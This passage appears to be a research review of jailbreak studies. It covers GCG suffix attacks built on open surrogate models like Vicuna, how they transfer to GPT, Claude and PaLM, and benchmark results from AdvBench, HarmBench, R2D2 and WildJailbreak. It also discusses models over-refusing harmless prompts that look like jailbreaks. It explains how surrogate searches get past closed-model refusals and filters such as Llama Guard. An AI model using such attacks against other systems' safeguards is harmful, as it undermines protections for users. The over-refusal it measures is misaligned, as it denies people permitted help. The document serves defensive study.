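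The rule raised the success rate above that of the best single text on each model by about 30 percentage points on PaLM 2, 12 on GPT-4 and 10 on Claude 1. It added only 7 points on GPT-3.5, because one text had already reached 79.6%. It added almost nothing on Claude 2, where hardly any attempt succeeded.

PaLM 2's figures include a second allowance of the same kind. The team took the most probable answer from GPT and Claude, but sampled PaLM 2's words partly at random because this made harmful answers more likely. They checked eight PaLM 2 answers for each input and counted a success if any was harmful. If each answer independently had a 5% chance of being harmful, at least one of eight would be harmful about 34% of the time. The 31.7% for the Vicuna text could therefore reflect a harmful-answer rate as low as about 5% per answer.

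With four texts and eight answers to each, PaLM 2 had up to 32 chances to fail on every request, while GPT-4 had at most four. PaLM 2's 66.0% is therefore not evidence that it was easier to jailbreak than GPT-4. Its zero for direct requests is more informative, because it presumably had eight chances to fail on each of those.

### Which headline figure to quote

Zou and colleagues report different attack success rates in their text and their table. The text gives 87.9% on GPT-3.5 and 53.6% on GPT-4, while the table gives 86.6% and 46.9%. Out of 388 requests, the difference is 5 for GPT-3.5 and 26 for GPT-4. The introduction gives a third figure, "up to 84%" for the two models together. Elsewhere the paper describes success on GPT-4 as over 50%, which the table does not support. Zou and colleagues may have updated the table and left older numbers in the text.

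The text also attributes the 87.9% and 53.6% figures to attacks developed on the two Vicuna models, whereas the any-of-four figures in the table include texts produced partly with Guanaco. According to the table, text from Vicuna alone broke GPT-3.5 about one time in three, but a reader could easily conclude that it did so nearly nine times out of ten.

### How much AdvBench can show

All 388 requests came from AdvBench, which contains 500 harmful requests and 500 harmful sentences. Zou and colleagues wrote 50 of the requests and 100 of the sentences by hand, then gave samples to Wizard-Vicuna-30B-Uncensored and had it write more in the same style. That model is a variant of Vicuna, so Vicuna was involved in both the attack and the test.

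A model that writes hundreds of requests from a few examples tends to repeat itself, which probably explains why Mazeika and colleagues found only 58 distinct behaviours in AdvBench. Differently worded requests for the same behaviour are still useful because a model may refuse one wording and not another, but they don't test whether an attack works on new kinds of harm. Some of the requests the team held back for testing were probably rewordings of those used in the search, so the 98% on Vicuna may overstate how universal the text was.

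Repetition also makes the percentages less precise. For 388 independent requests, a success rate of 34.5% has a margin of error of about 5 points. If the requests were equivalent to only 58 independent ones, the margin would be about 12 points. The differences between GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and PaLM 2 under the Vicuna text are too small to be meaningful in either case, but Claude's rate is far below the others even with the wider margin.

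It is also uncertain how responses were scored. Zou and colleagues counted a response as a success if the model made a reasonable attempt at the request, which they say could require human judgment. Mazeika and colleagues, however, list AdvBench's scoring method as phrase matching, which can count useless answers as successes. Such errors are unlikely to explain the whole effect, because the same requests without the added text had success rates of 8.0% or less on all five models.

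AdvBench became a standard despite these problems. In 2025, *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attack on Large Language Models* still described it as one of the most widely used sets for testing attacks, and GCG as one of the most widely used methods for comparison. The paper also reports tests on HarmBench and JailbreakBench, so its results depend less on AdvBench's repeated requests.

### What the developers said and changed

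The team shared preliminary results with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic before publishing. On the day the paper came out, Metz (2023) reported in the *New York Times* that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had learned of the methods earlier that week.

In their statements to Metz, none of the three companies disputed the finding. Anthropic said it was researching ways to stop such attacks and that there was more work to do. OpenAI thanked the researchers and said it was working to make its models more robust. Google said it had built guardrails into Bard and would keep improving them.

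WIRED then reported that each company had blocked the specific attacks in the paper but had not found a way to block such attacks in general. Kolter sent the magazine new texts that worked on both ChatGPT and Bard, and said his group had thousands more. Companies can easily block a known text, but anyone with the surrogate's weights can search for another.

Even the published texts did not all stop working. On their project page, Zou and colleagues had predicted that some of the exact texts would fail after a while. In a December talk, more than four months later, Kolter tried one on ChatGPT in front of an audience, and it worked at the first attempt. It appears to be the text that the paper prints with its ChatGPT example, though he used it with a different request. He had warned that it worked only about half the time and that GPT-4 was harder to break. One demonstration can't establish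 the success rate, but it shows that whatever OpenAI had done in July was either very narrow or no longer in place for GPT-3.5.

HarmBench's figures are consistent with this. Between June and November 2023, GPT-3.5 became much harder to break with hand-written templates, but not with GCG-Transfer.

Anthropic's models changed more. Kolter said Claude 1 had become much more robust since the paper, and he believed Anthropic had added some protection first used in Claude 2, though he did not know what it was. His group could still get past the protection with some manual work, so he thought the automated attack failed because its search was not yet good enough. That is a reasonable guess, but the group had not demonstrated it.

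Filters could explain part of Claude's resistance. Zou and colleagues thought that Claude's chat website screened inputs before they reached the model but that its API did not. Mazeika and colleagues, who tested Claude some months later, reported filters on the API too. Anthropic may have added them in between, or one team may have been mistaken.

Zou and colleagues doubted that filters would keep working for long, since attackers had defeated similar detectors for images. Kolter said in his talk that on the day Meta released Llama Guard, its open safety classifier, his group found text that made it label a request about bomb-making as safe. But his group had Llama Guard's weights and could run the search on it directly. Attackers don't have that access to a closed filter, so they would again need a surrogate or many queries.

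### The argument over open weights

The paper also became part of a dispute over whether companies should release model weights. Meta had made Llama 2 freely available that month. *AI Safety Newsletter #17*, published by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit where two of the paper's authors worked, presented the attack as another risk of that decision, because a weakness found in Meta's model could be used against GPT-4, Bard and Claude. The point about shared weaknesses is fair, but Llama 2 was the wrong example because the texts in the transfer test came from Vicuna and Guanaco, which researchers had built on the first LLaMA. That model's weights had leaked months earlier, so a more cautious release of Llama 2 would not have prevented this attack.

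Metz reported Meta's position that openness speeds up progress and helps people understand the risks. This case gives some support to the claim about understanding risks. University researchers found the weakness using public weights and told the companies before telling anyone else. They then published the full method but held back some of the texts. They reasoned that the techniques were simple, that any dedicated team would have found them eventually, and that hand-written jailbreaks were already widespread, so publication would add little harm for the time being.

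## Why did those attacks transfer, and how reliably?

Text from GCG searches on Vicuna transferred mostly to models with weak refusals. Vicuna's training on ChatGPT conversations probably also helped the attacks transfer to GPT-3.5, though the evidence is indirect. Transfer was unreliable even with surrogates that had worked in the original GCG paper. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) ran new searches on three sets of those surrogates. The texts they found had no effect on Llama 2 7B Chat, Google's Gemma 7B, or the newer of two Starling models.

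### Three explanations and their predictions

- **Kinship.** Vicuna learned from ChatGPT's answers, so it may have picked up ChatGPT's weaknesses along with its refusals. Text from Vicuna should then work best on GPT models, especially GPT-3.5, and text from a surrogate trained on Claude's answers should work best on Claude.
- **Shared features.** Language models learn from much the same web text, so they may come to represent language in similar ways, and the same inputs may mislead them. Text should then transfer even between models with no common teacher, and more often between models whose internal representations are alike.
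- **Target weakness.** An attack may succeed wherever refusal training is thin. The choice of surrogate should then matter little, and a well-trained model should resist even text that an attacker developed on it.

Zou and colleagues' attack succeeded less often on GPT-4 than on GPT-3.5, and hardly ever on Claude 2. They cautioned that this might be because GPT-4 and Claude 2 were less closely related to the surrogate, Vicuna, and not because newer models were more robust. Vicuna is in a sense a distilled version of GPT-3.5, meaning that it learned by imitating that model's outputs. In research on image classifiers, attacks transfer much better between distilled models than between independent ones. Zou and colleagues also thought that some transfer might be normal between any models trained on similar sources, since their attack text sometimes worked on Bard and Claude.

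*Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?* (2023) offers a possible explanation for shared features. In the model it examines, gibberish found by an automated search had an internal representation close to that of the harmful text the search was meant to produce. The gibberish may therefore have a meaning for the model that humans can't see, and another model trained on similar language could learn the same meaning. This was a hypothesis, and the paper calls transfer an open problem.

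### What HarmBench's transfer results favour

The table shows success rates in per cent on HarmBench's standard requests, and how many percentage points higher GCG-Transfer's rate is than that of direct requests. PAIR's rate roughly indicates how easily a model can be jailbroken without a surrogate model.

| Model | Direct request | GCG-Transfer | Uplift | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 46.0 | 84.3 | +38.3 | 61.0 |
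| Zephyr 7B | 83.0 | 78.6 | −4.4 | 70.0 |
| Baichuan 2 7B | 14.0 | 64.0 | +50.0 | 38.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (November) | 35.0 | 55.8 | +20.8 | 41.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (June) | 16.5 | 45.6 | +29.1 | 51.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (November) | 7.0 | 21.0 | +14.0 | 39.0 |
| Gemini Pro | 11.5 | 15.6 | +4.1 | 35.6 |
| GPT-4 (June) | 10.0 | 14.0 | +4.0 | 38.5 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 0.0 | 16.8 | +16.8 | 7.5 |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 0.5 | 13.0 | +12.5 | 15.0 |
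| Llama 2 70B Chat | 0.0 | 15.2 | +15.2 | 7.5 |
| Claude 2 | 0.0 | 1.2 | +1.2 | 2.0 |
| R2D2 | 1.0 | 0.0 | −1.0 | 57.5 |

The attack success rate on Mistral was 84.3%, higher than the 71.8% on Vicuna 13B, which was used in the search. Mazeika and colleagues mention no ChatGPT data in their account of Mistral's training, so a link through that data is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Either shared features or a weak target would produce a high rate, so this figure can't distinguish between them.

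The 78.6% attack success rate on Zephyr is consistent with Zephyr being a weak target, but it is hardly evidence of transfer, because direct requests succeeded slightly more often. Zephyr is also related to Vicuna through its training on GPT-3.5 dialogues.

The best evidence for kinship comes from the GPT models. In June, PAIR succeeded 13 percentage points more often on GPT-3.5 than on GPT-4, while GCG-Transfer succeeded 32 points more often. In November, PAIR's success rates on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 Turbo were almost equal, but GCG-Transfer still succeeded 35 points more often on GPT-3.5. Some of the November gap arose because GPT-3.5 complied with more direct requests. However, GCG-Transfer's gain over direct requests, as a share of the largest possible gain, was 35% and 32% on the two versions of GPT-3.5 and only 4% and 15% on the two versions of GPT-4. GPT-3.5 was therefore unusually vulnerable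 to text developed partly on its imitator, as we would expect if kinship helps attacks transfer.

Baichuan 2 7B complicates this argument. PAIR's success rate on it was about the same as on GPT-4, but GCG-Transfer's was 64.0%, higher than on either version of GPT-3.5. Mazeika and colleagues describe safety training for Baichuan 2 but mention no connection with ChatGPT. The HarmBench results cannot rule out the possibility that many models in 2023 were vulnerable to automated token searches and GPT-4 was an exception, in which case GPT-3.5's high rates need no special explanation.

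Kinship also predicts that GPT-4 would be easier to attack than Gemini Pro, but the June GPT-4's rate was slightly lower. Gemini's filters, if they had any effect, would have lowered its rate. Claude 2's 1.2% fits all three explanations. Claude 2 has no known link to Vicuna, and PAIR succeeded against it only 2.0% of the time, so either strong refusals or filters alone could explain the result.

Llama 2 Chat is better evidence that transfer depends on the target's weakness. The search used the 7B and 13B versions, but the resulting text still failed more than four times out of five on both. It failed at about the same rate on the 70B version, which the search did not use. Including the smaller versions may still have helped the attack somewhat. Meade and colleagues found that text developed only on Vicuna and Guanaco had no effect on Llama 2 7B Chat, so perhaps most of HarmBench's 16.8% success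 rate came from having Llama models in the search. This is only a guess, because the two studies used different requests and judges.

Shared features did not make transfer inevitable. The strongest evidence is R2D2, which Mazeika and colleagues trained to resist GCG. It has the same base model as Zephyr and was trained on the same UltraChat dialogues, yet GCG-Transfer succeeded on 78.6% of requests to Zephyr and on none to R2D2. Zephyr also went through DPO, but the training against GCG is by far the most likely cause of such a large difference.

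PAIR still succeeded on R2D2 57.5% of the time. A model's refusals can therefore be strong against token searches but weak against persuasive prose, so no single measure of "thin refusal training" would rank models in the same order under every attack.

### Changing the surrogate

HarmBench used the same four surrogates for every target, which makes it hard to test whether attacks transfer better between related models. Changing the surrogates while keeping the target fixed is more informative. In the original transfer test, adding Guanaco to the search raised the success rate on Claude 1 from 2.6% to 37.6%. The target's weakness alone cannot explain this rise, because the target did not change. A simple family relationship cannot explain it either, because Guanaco has no known link to Anthropic's models. Shared features could explain it, but so could luck, because the comparison involves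 only three texts.

Zou and colleagues wrote that the ultimate test of whether distillation helps attacks transfer would be to make similarly distilled versions of Claude, GPT-4 and other models and see whether the attack then worked better. They reported one such result, in which attack text developed on LLaMA models fine-tuned on Claude's outputs had a higher average success rate on a group of black-box models than text developed on their other surrogates.

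An average over several targets can't support kinship, even though this result appears to, because kinship predicts a higher success rate on Claude in particular. If one of five targets were a Claude model, and the new surrogate raised the success rate on that model alone from zero to 50%, the average would rise by 10 points. The average would rise by the same amount if the rate rose by 10 points on every model, which would suggest only that the surrogate was good in general.

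Meade and colleagues came closer to the proposed test, although they were asking a different question. They fine-tuned the Llama 2 base model on answers from Llama 2 7B Chat to find out whether a student model would inherit its teacher's robustness. The student did inherit the refusals when there was no attack, and an average of 0.2% of its answers to five sets of harmful requests were harmful, compared with none of the teacher's and 12.0% of Vicuna 7B's. But GCG overcame the student's refusals early in the search, while the teacher was much harder to break.

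The student and the teacher had the same base model and gave similar answers, but this was not enough to make text developed on the student work on the teacher. The student was one of 21 surrogates or groups of surrogates in the study, and text developed on even the best of them had almost no effect on Llama 2 7B Chat.

This also suggests why an attack might work on Vicuna and fail on GPT-4. A student that imitates a heavily trained model can learn when to refuse without learning to keep refusing under attack. An attack that exploits this weakness may not work on the teacher. But this evidence comes from a single student of an exceptionally resistant teacher. GPT-3.5 was much less resistant to attack than Llama 2 Chat, so its relationship to Vicuna may still have helped attacks transfer.

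### How often a search finds text that transfers

Meade and colleagues call a text "universal" if it works on every model, the property that Zou and colleagues called transferable. They retitled the published version *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* and claim there only that the texts are "not consistently transferable". Their evidence supports this weaker claim better, since they accept that transferable texts exist and question only how reliably GCG finds them.

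They tested 13 open models, including Vicuna, Koala, Guanaco, Llama 2 Chat, Gemma and Starling. Because AdvBench is repetitive, they used a varied subset of 50 requests, 25 for the searches and 25 held back. They ran three searches for each of the 21 surrogates or groups, which produced 63 texts, and used Llama Guard as the judge. They measured uplift and set negative values to zero.

Texts from the original paper's surrogates had some effect on Guanaco 7B and MosaicML's MPT 7B Chat, though texts from some surrogate groups had none. The texts did poorly on OpenChat and all the Llama 2, Gemma and Starling models. This test should have favoured the attack, because it used the same 25 requests as the searches.

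Llama Guard may have made transfer look somewhat rarer than it was, because it missed nearly half of the successful jailbreaks in the test by Chao and colleagues. At that error rate, a true success rate of 40% would appear as roughly 20%, but it would be unlikely to appear as zero.

Transfer often failed even within a model family. Text developed on Llama 2 7B Chat did not work reliably on the 13B version, or vice versa. Shared features would predict easy transfer between these models, which come from the same developer and had similar training. But the searches had hardly succeeded on the surrogates themselves, so there was little success to transfer. Of three texts developed on Llama 2 13B Chat, two produced no harmful answer from that model on any of the 25 requests. The average uplift was 4 points, so the third text must have worked on three requests.

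To check their method, Meade and colleagues also repeated part of the original paper's single-model test, using the same keyword-matching judge. The table gives the success rates, in per cent, of attack text used on the model it was found on, with the standard deviation over three searches.

| Model and requests | Zou and colleagues | Meade and colleagues, best of three | Meade and colleagues, average of three |
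|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B, requests used in the search | 100.0 | 96.2 | 88.5 ± 13.3 |
| Vicuna 7B, new requests | 98.0 | 93.3 | 75.8 ± 20.8 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat, requests used in the search | 88.0 | 84.6 | 50.0 ± 30.0 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat, new requests | 84.0 | 59.7 | 38.0 ± 19.8 |

The best of three searches came close to the original figures in three of the four rows, but an average search did much worse. On new requests to Llama 2 Chat, the average was less than half the original rate.

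This variation makes the original comparison of surrogates less convincing. If two searches on the same model can produce texts with such different success rates, the jump on Claude 1 after Guanaco was added might be partly due to a lucky search. Three or more searches for each group of surrogates would have shown how much of it was luck.

Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4, as expected if attacks transfer better between more closely related models. They reasonably gave these results little weight because OpenAI might have patched either model without announcing it, and outsiders did not know what filters or system prompts it used.

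Attacks transferred much more reliably between requests than between models, so a single text could be a serious problem for one model and harmless to another. On four models trained to refuse by ordinary fine-tuning, texts that worked on the 25 requests used in the search worked even more often on the 25 held back. They also worked on requests from other collections not used in the search, including requests for hate speech.

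### Does preference training stop transfer?

Meade and colleagues attribute the pattern to how developers trained each model to refuse. Llama 2 Chat, Gemma and Starling were safety-trained on preferences between answers, using reinforcement learning or DPO. Vicuna, Koala and several models the team trained had learned only by imitating example answers. The team found that GCG broke this second group faster and more often, and that attack text optimized on other models generally transferred to it more.

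This is good evidence for target weakness, because several of the imitators seemed safe until someone attacked them. One was a version of Llama 2 fine-tuned on a general instruction set with 2,000 safety examples added. It gave harmful answers to only 2.1% of plain requests, but it was highly susceptible to attack text found by searching directly on it and to attack text developed on other models.

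The role of preference training is less certain. Starling and OpenChat ran with Llama 2's cautious system prompt, under which OpenChat gave harmful answers to about 2% of plain requests and the older Starling to about 3%. In HarmBench, direct requests succeeded more than half the time on both models, and GCG-Transfer succeeded 75.0% of the time on Starling. Different requests and judges account for some of the difference, but Starling's apparent resistance may be due more to the system prompt than to its preference training. OpenChat also resisted transfer, although it had no safety training of that kind.

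The system prompt can't fully explain which models resisted the attacks. Gemma resisted them without a system prompt, while the student of Llama 2 Chat was easily jailbroken even though it had Llama 2's prompt throughout its training.

Preference training aimed at safety does not guarantee resistance either. GCG-Transfer succeeded about 60% of the time on Baichuan 2, even though that model had reinforcement learning for harmlessness. The amount and quality of safety training probably matter more than whether it used preferences. Llama 2 Chat had several rounds of manual red teaming in addition to preference training, so its results cannot be used to separate the effects of the two.

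### Measuring how alike two models are

Unlike HarmBench or Meade and colleagues, *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) measured shared features directly. The study tested 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. It combined 33 known kinds of jailbreak with 313 harmful requests to make 10,329 inputs, and collected ten responses to each input from every model. The StrongREJECT evaluator scored each response from 0 to 1.

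An input's strength on a model is the average of its ten scores. Its success is the highest of the ten, and a score above 0.5 counts as a jailbreak. An input that scores 0.9 once and zero nine times has a strength of only 0.09 but still counts as a jailbreak.

To measure similarity, they gave every model the same 10,000 harmless prompts. For each prompt, they found the 100 others that lay closest to it in the model's internal representation. The similarity of two models is then

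(neighbours found in both models) / (neighbours found in either model)

If two models share 50 of their 100 neighbours for each prompt, their two lists contain 150 distinct neighbours in total, so their similarity is 50/150, or about 0.33. All the prompts are harmless, so the measure should not simply reflect which requests the models refuse.

Angell and colleagues then tested how well an input's strength on one model predicts its success on another. They compared all 380 ordered pairs of models (190 if direction is ignored). No pair with high similarity had weak transfer, but some with low similarity had strong transfer, so similarity appears to help without being necessary. The relationship was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

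These results support the shared-features explanation, but the transfer measure doesn't show how often attacks succeed on the target. It is the probability that an input which succeeds on the target was stronger on the source model than an input which fails. A target that resists 99% of the inputs can therefore score highly if the few that work were among the strongest on the source. This may explain how "no weak transfer between similar models" is consistent with Meade and colleagues' failures within the Llama 2 family, though the two studies also used different models and attacks.

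The other reservation is that only six of the 20 models had 14 billion parameters or more, which makes 15 pairs, and three of those six were successive 70B versions of Llama 3. With so few larger models, the tight relationship among them may partly reflect how closely some are related.

To test whether similarity causes transfer, Angell and colleagues trained three student models only on replies that teacher models from other families gave to harmless requests. Llama 3.1 8B was the teacher for Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B for Llama 3.2 3B, and Gemma 2 27B for Qwen 2.5 14B. Similarity between teacher and student rose from 0.28 to 0.42 for the Gemma and Qwen pair, so the two models shared 59 of every 100 neighbours instead of 44. It rose by 0.10 to 0.12 for the other two pairs.

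For all three pairs, jailbreaks that were strong on the student then did better on the teacher. This is the best evidence so far for kinship, and it connects kinship with shared features. A student that imitates a teacher's ordinary answers seems to acquire some of the teacher's internal representation and some of its weaknesses. Vicuna could have acquired weaknesses from ChatGPT in the same way, even from conversations that had nothing to do with harmful requests.

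Part of this increase could come from how the researchers chose the inputs. In the test with existing jailbreaks, the inputs and the teacher stayed the same, and only the set of inputs that counted as strong on the student changed. If training made the student harder to jailbreak, only the most powerful inputs would still qualify, and their average success on the teacher would rise even if the two models had become no more similar. The researchers avoided most of this problem in a second test, where they ran new GCG searches on each student before and after its training and found that the later texts transferred better. A comparison with a student that had learned from an unrelated model would have helped show whether the choice of teacher mattered.

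Angell and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks exploit a flaw in how models represent text, not only gaps in safety training, so they recommend classifiers outside the model. Results for R2D2 and Llama 2 Chat suggest that safety training can still block much of the transfer, so the flaw, if it is one, does not make every related model equally vulnerable. Angell and colleagues tested no closed models, and Meade and colleagues' tests of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 date from 2024. Neither study can show whether jailbreak text from a small open model still works on a current assistant.

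## Are later academic models harder to jailbreak?

Later academic models refuse far more harmful requests than Vicuna or Zephyr did, and they withstand many published jailbreaks. Most of the improvement comes from safety data that developers began adding to public training recipes in 2024. The improvement is largest on attacks that resemble the training data. One early model that withstood GCG was still easy to jailbreak with other attacks.

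### Training Zephyr's base model against GCG

Mazeika and colleagues trained R2D2 to resist GCG. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B, which is also Zephyr's base model, using Zephyr's code for 16 hours on eight A100 processors. Instead of teaching refusals with a fixed list of harmful prompts, as developers usually do, they trained the model on attacks that they kept updating to exploit its current weaknesses.

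The main obstacle was speed, because GCG took about 20 minutes to produce a single attack on a 7B model. The team therefore kept a pool of 180 attacks and improved a few of them at each training step instead of starting afresh. They also reset part of the pool from time to time to keep it varied. Each step then adjusted the model to reduce the sum of three losses:

L_total = L_away + L_toward + L_SFT

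GCG is designed to make the model begin its answer by agreeing. If p is the probability of that opening, then L_away = −log(1 − p), which is about 2.3 when p is 0.9 and about 0.1 when p is 0.1, so the penalty is largest for the attacks that are closest to working. L_toward = −log q, where q is the probability of a fixed refusal, so it falls as the refusal becomes more likely. L_SFT is the ordinary fine-tuning loss on UltraChat dialogues, which keeps the model useful for conversation.

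The table gives the ASR in per cent on all 400 of HarmBench's text behaviours. Zephyr's rates are lower here than on standard behaviours alone because the full set includes the copyright requests, which rarely succeed on any model.

| Attack | Zephyr 7B | R2D2 |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 69.5 | 5.5 |
| GCG-Transfer | 61.1 | 0.0 |
| Human templates | 66.0 | 13.6 |
| AutoDAN | 75.0 | 17.0 |
| PAIR | 58.8 | 48.0 |
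| TAP-Transfer | 69.3 | 54.3 |
| TAP | 66.5 | 60.8 |

R2D2 had the lowest GCG success rate of any HarmBench model the team could run the attack on, well below Llama 2 7B Chat's 32.5%. But against TAP, it was hardly better than Zephyr.

R2D2's training explains much of this difference. L_away directly opposes GCG's objective, and after training GCG could no longer make the model likely to open by agreeing. TAP and PAIR don't aim for any particular opening, and their prompts are fluent prose, unlike the gibberish in R2D2's training pool. Mazeika and colleagues found the least improvement against the attacks that differed most from GCG, and suggested training against several kinds of attack at once.

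R2D2 seems to have partly learned to react to gibberish instead of harm. It complied with 48.0% of contextual requests when they were asked plainly, but with only 21.0% under GCG and none under GCG-Transfer. Zephyr's rates were 86.0%, 90.0% and 82.3%, which is evidence against the added text simply having confused R2D2.

Recognising gibberish can't fully explain R2D2's resistance, because it also resisted most hand-written templates, which are readable prose, and complied with only 1.0% of plain standard requests, compared with 83.0% for Zephyr. The training seems to have taught it to refuse blatant requests and familiar kinds of jailbreak, but not requests carefully disguised by an attacker model.

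On MT-Bench, a test of general knowledge and conversation, R2D2 scored 6.0 and Mistral 7B Instruct scored 6.5. Mazeika and colleagues take this as a sign that training against GCG can preserve general performance. But the two models' training also differed in other ways, so the half-point difference does not isolate the effect of training against GCG. HarmBench contains no harmless requests, so it does not measure whether R2D2 began refusing those too.

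### Adding public safety data to Tulu 2

Few academic developers could afford to generate attacks throughout training, and a good fixed set of safety examples would have been cheaper. But leading developers kept their safety data private even when they released their models' weights, as *WildTeaming at Scale* points out. The researchers behind it tried to fill this gap with WildJailbreak, a public set of about 262,000 prompts with answers. It has four parts:

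- 50,050 plain harmful requests, with refusals.
- 50,050 plain harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, with helpful answers.
- 82,728 harmful requests rewritten as jailbreaks, with refusals.
- 78,706 harmless requests rewritten to look like jailbreaks, with helpful answers.

GPT-4 wrote the plain requests and GPT-3.5 wrote the answers. For the other two parts, the researchers applied jailbreak tactics they had collected from users' conversations with chatbots.

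They then tested WildJailbreak with Tulu 2's training recipe. They first removed every example with a refusal from the original training mix, because some answers refused and then complied anyway, which could keep a model from learning to refuse consistently. They added 200,000 WildJailbreak examples, 50,000 from each of its four parts, to the remaining 300,000 and fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on the result. For comparison, they also trained one version without safety data and one with older public safety data.

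The first three rows of the table give attack success rates, and the next two give the share of harmless prompts the model refused, all in per cent. Lower is better in these five rows, and higher is better in the last two. AlpacaEval measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers to those of a reference model.

| Test | Original Tulu 2 mix | Refusals removed | With older safety data | With WildJailbreak |
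|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, direct requests | 20.8 | 59.1 | 66.0 | 3.1 |
| Hand-written templates | 49.7 | 66.0 | 27.3 | 14.0 |
| WildJailbreak's test jailbreaks | 60.4 | 71.0 | 67.7 | 1.7 |
| Harmless, but sounds harmful (XSTest) | 9.6 | 8.4 | 7.6 | 8.8 |
| Harmless, but looks like a jailbreak | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| MT-Bench score | 5.87 | 5.84 | 6.10 | 6.29 |
| AlpacaEval win rate (%) | 72.7 | 75.9 | 70.4 | 74.6 |

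The first column supplies the baseline that was missing from the earlier attack results on Tulu 2. Trained on its original data, the model complied with 20.8% of direct requests, almost the same as Vicuna 7B's 21.5%. Tulu 2 was therefore more like Vicuna than Zephyr: it refused most plain requests, and jailbreaks overcame its refusals. (The earlier attack results were for a version with DPO, which this one did not have.)

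Removing the refusals from the training data nearly tripled compliance with direct requests. It also raised the rate of toxic text on ToxiGen from 3.3% to 65.9%, close to the 64.0% that Tulu 2's developers had measured for Zephyr. This is good evidence that much of the difference between the academic models of 2023 came from whether their developers had kept refusals in the training data.

Training on WildJailbreak reduced the success rate of every kind of harmful request in the table, with few apparent side effects. The model refused harmless prompts about as often as the original Tulu 2 did. Compared with the version without refusals, its AlpacaEval win rate fell by about one point and its MT-Bench score rose. Half of the added examples were harmless prompts with helpful answers, which may have contributed to that rise, but they can't be the only reason, because a version trained on just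 the harmful half also improved, to 6.06.

The older safety data helped much less, and the model trained with it complied with more direct requests than the version with no safety data. The researchers suggest that the older collections were designed to show which of two answers is better, and that the better answer may still be a poor one to imitate. The success rate of hand-written templates fell from 66.0% to 27.3%, but the added data included jailbreak prompts from the same collection as this test. The model had apparently learned to handle familiar prompts without becoming safer in general.

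WildJailbreak has a milder form of the same problem, because its test jailbreaks come from the same method as its training jailbreaks. The success rate of the test jailbreaks fell from 60.4% to 1.7%, while that of templates from another collection fell from 49.7% to 14.0%. The second result is a better guide to how the model would respond to unfamiliar attacks, although both tests use fixed prompts rather than an attacker that adapts to the model.

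### Over-refusal and what prevents it

The researchers also trained versions on only some parts of WildJailbreak to see how much the harmless examples helped prevent over-refusal (refusing harmless requests). The table gives the results in per cent, and lower is better throughout.

| Safety data added | Direct requests, ASR | Test jailbreaks, ASR | Jailbreak-like harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
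| All four parts | 3.1 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| Harmful parts only | 5.7 | 0.2 | 54.4 |
| Plain parts only | 1.9 | 57.5 | 1.2 |
| Jailbreak-style parts only | 20.8 | 2.5 | 2.8 |

The test jailbreaks succeeded least often (0.2%) against the model trained only on harmful examples, but that model also refused more than half of the harmless prompts that looked like jailbreaks. It had presumably learned to reject the form of a jailbreak regardless of the request inside, as OpenAI's November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 seems to have done with well-known templates.

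A developer who measured over-refusal with XSTest alone would have missed this problem. The model refused 10.0% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, compared with 8.8% for the model trained on all four parts. XSTest's prompts contain alarming words but are otherwise plain questions, so they don't expose a model's tendency to refuse elaborate ones.

Refusing direct harmful requests and resisting jailbreaks are partly separate skills. The version trained only on plain examples refused nearly all direct requests but complied with 57.5% of the test jailbreaks, hardly fewer than the original Tulu 2. The version trained only on jailbreak-style examples resisted the jailbreaks but complied with a fifth of the direct requests. This supports the view that Vicuna's developers could not have made it robust just by adding more ordinary refusals.

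The amount of data also mattered. Adding only 2,000 safety examples made a clear difference, but to get satisfactory responses more than 95% of the time, the researchers had to mix up to 60,000 safety examples with 150,000 general ones. They counted a response as satisfactory if the model did not comply with a harmful request or did not refuse a harmless one, and they weighted the two kinds of request equally.

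### Tulu 3

AI2 included WildJailbreak in its next public recipe. In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 at three sizes, from 8B to 405B. They used supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers, then DPO, and finally reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which rewards answers that a program can check, such as the solution to a maths problem. About 111,000 of the 939,344 prompts for supervised fine-tuning concerned safety or other requests that a model should decline. Of these, 50,000 came from WildJailbreak and another 50,000 from WildGuardMix, a related collection.

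Their safety scores give the percentage of prompts that the model handled correctly, by refusing a harmful request or complying with a harmless one, so a higher score is safer, the opposite of an ASR. The WildGuard classifier classifies each response as a refusal or not.

The HarmBench test here has 321 plain requests with no attack, and XSTest mixes harmful prompts with harmless ones that sound harmful. Slightly more than half of the WildGuardTest prompts are plain, and the rest are jailbreak-style. The last three rows before the average are jailbreak tests. JailbreakTrigger covers 13 attack methods, Do-Anything-Now combines hand-written templates with HarmBench requests, and WildJailbreakTest includes harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks.

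| Test | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu 3 8B after supervised fine-tuning | After DPO | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, direct requests | 82.8 | 98.4 | 94.4 | 94.7 |
| XSTest | 92.7 | 90.4 | 92.4 | 93.3 |
| WildGuardTest | 86.2 | 99.2 | 98.9 | 98.5 |
| JailbreakTrigger | 78.8 | 95.8 | 87.0 | 85.5 |
| Do-Anything-Now | 45.0 | 88.3 | 69.7 | 62.0 |
| WildJailbreakTest | 65.6 | 86.7 | 81.1 | 78.8 |
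| Average | 75.2 | 93.1 | 87.2 | 85.5 |

The next table gives the same scores for the 70B version.

| Test | Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | Qwen 2.5 72B Instruct | Tulu 3 70B after supervised fine-tuning | After DPO | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, direct requests | 80.6 | 86.3 | 98.8 | 97.8 | 97.8 |
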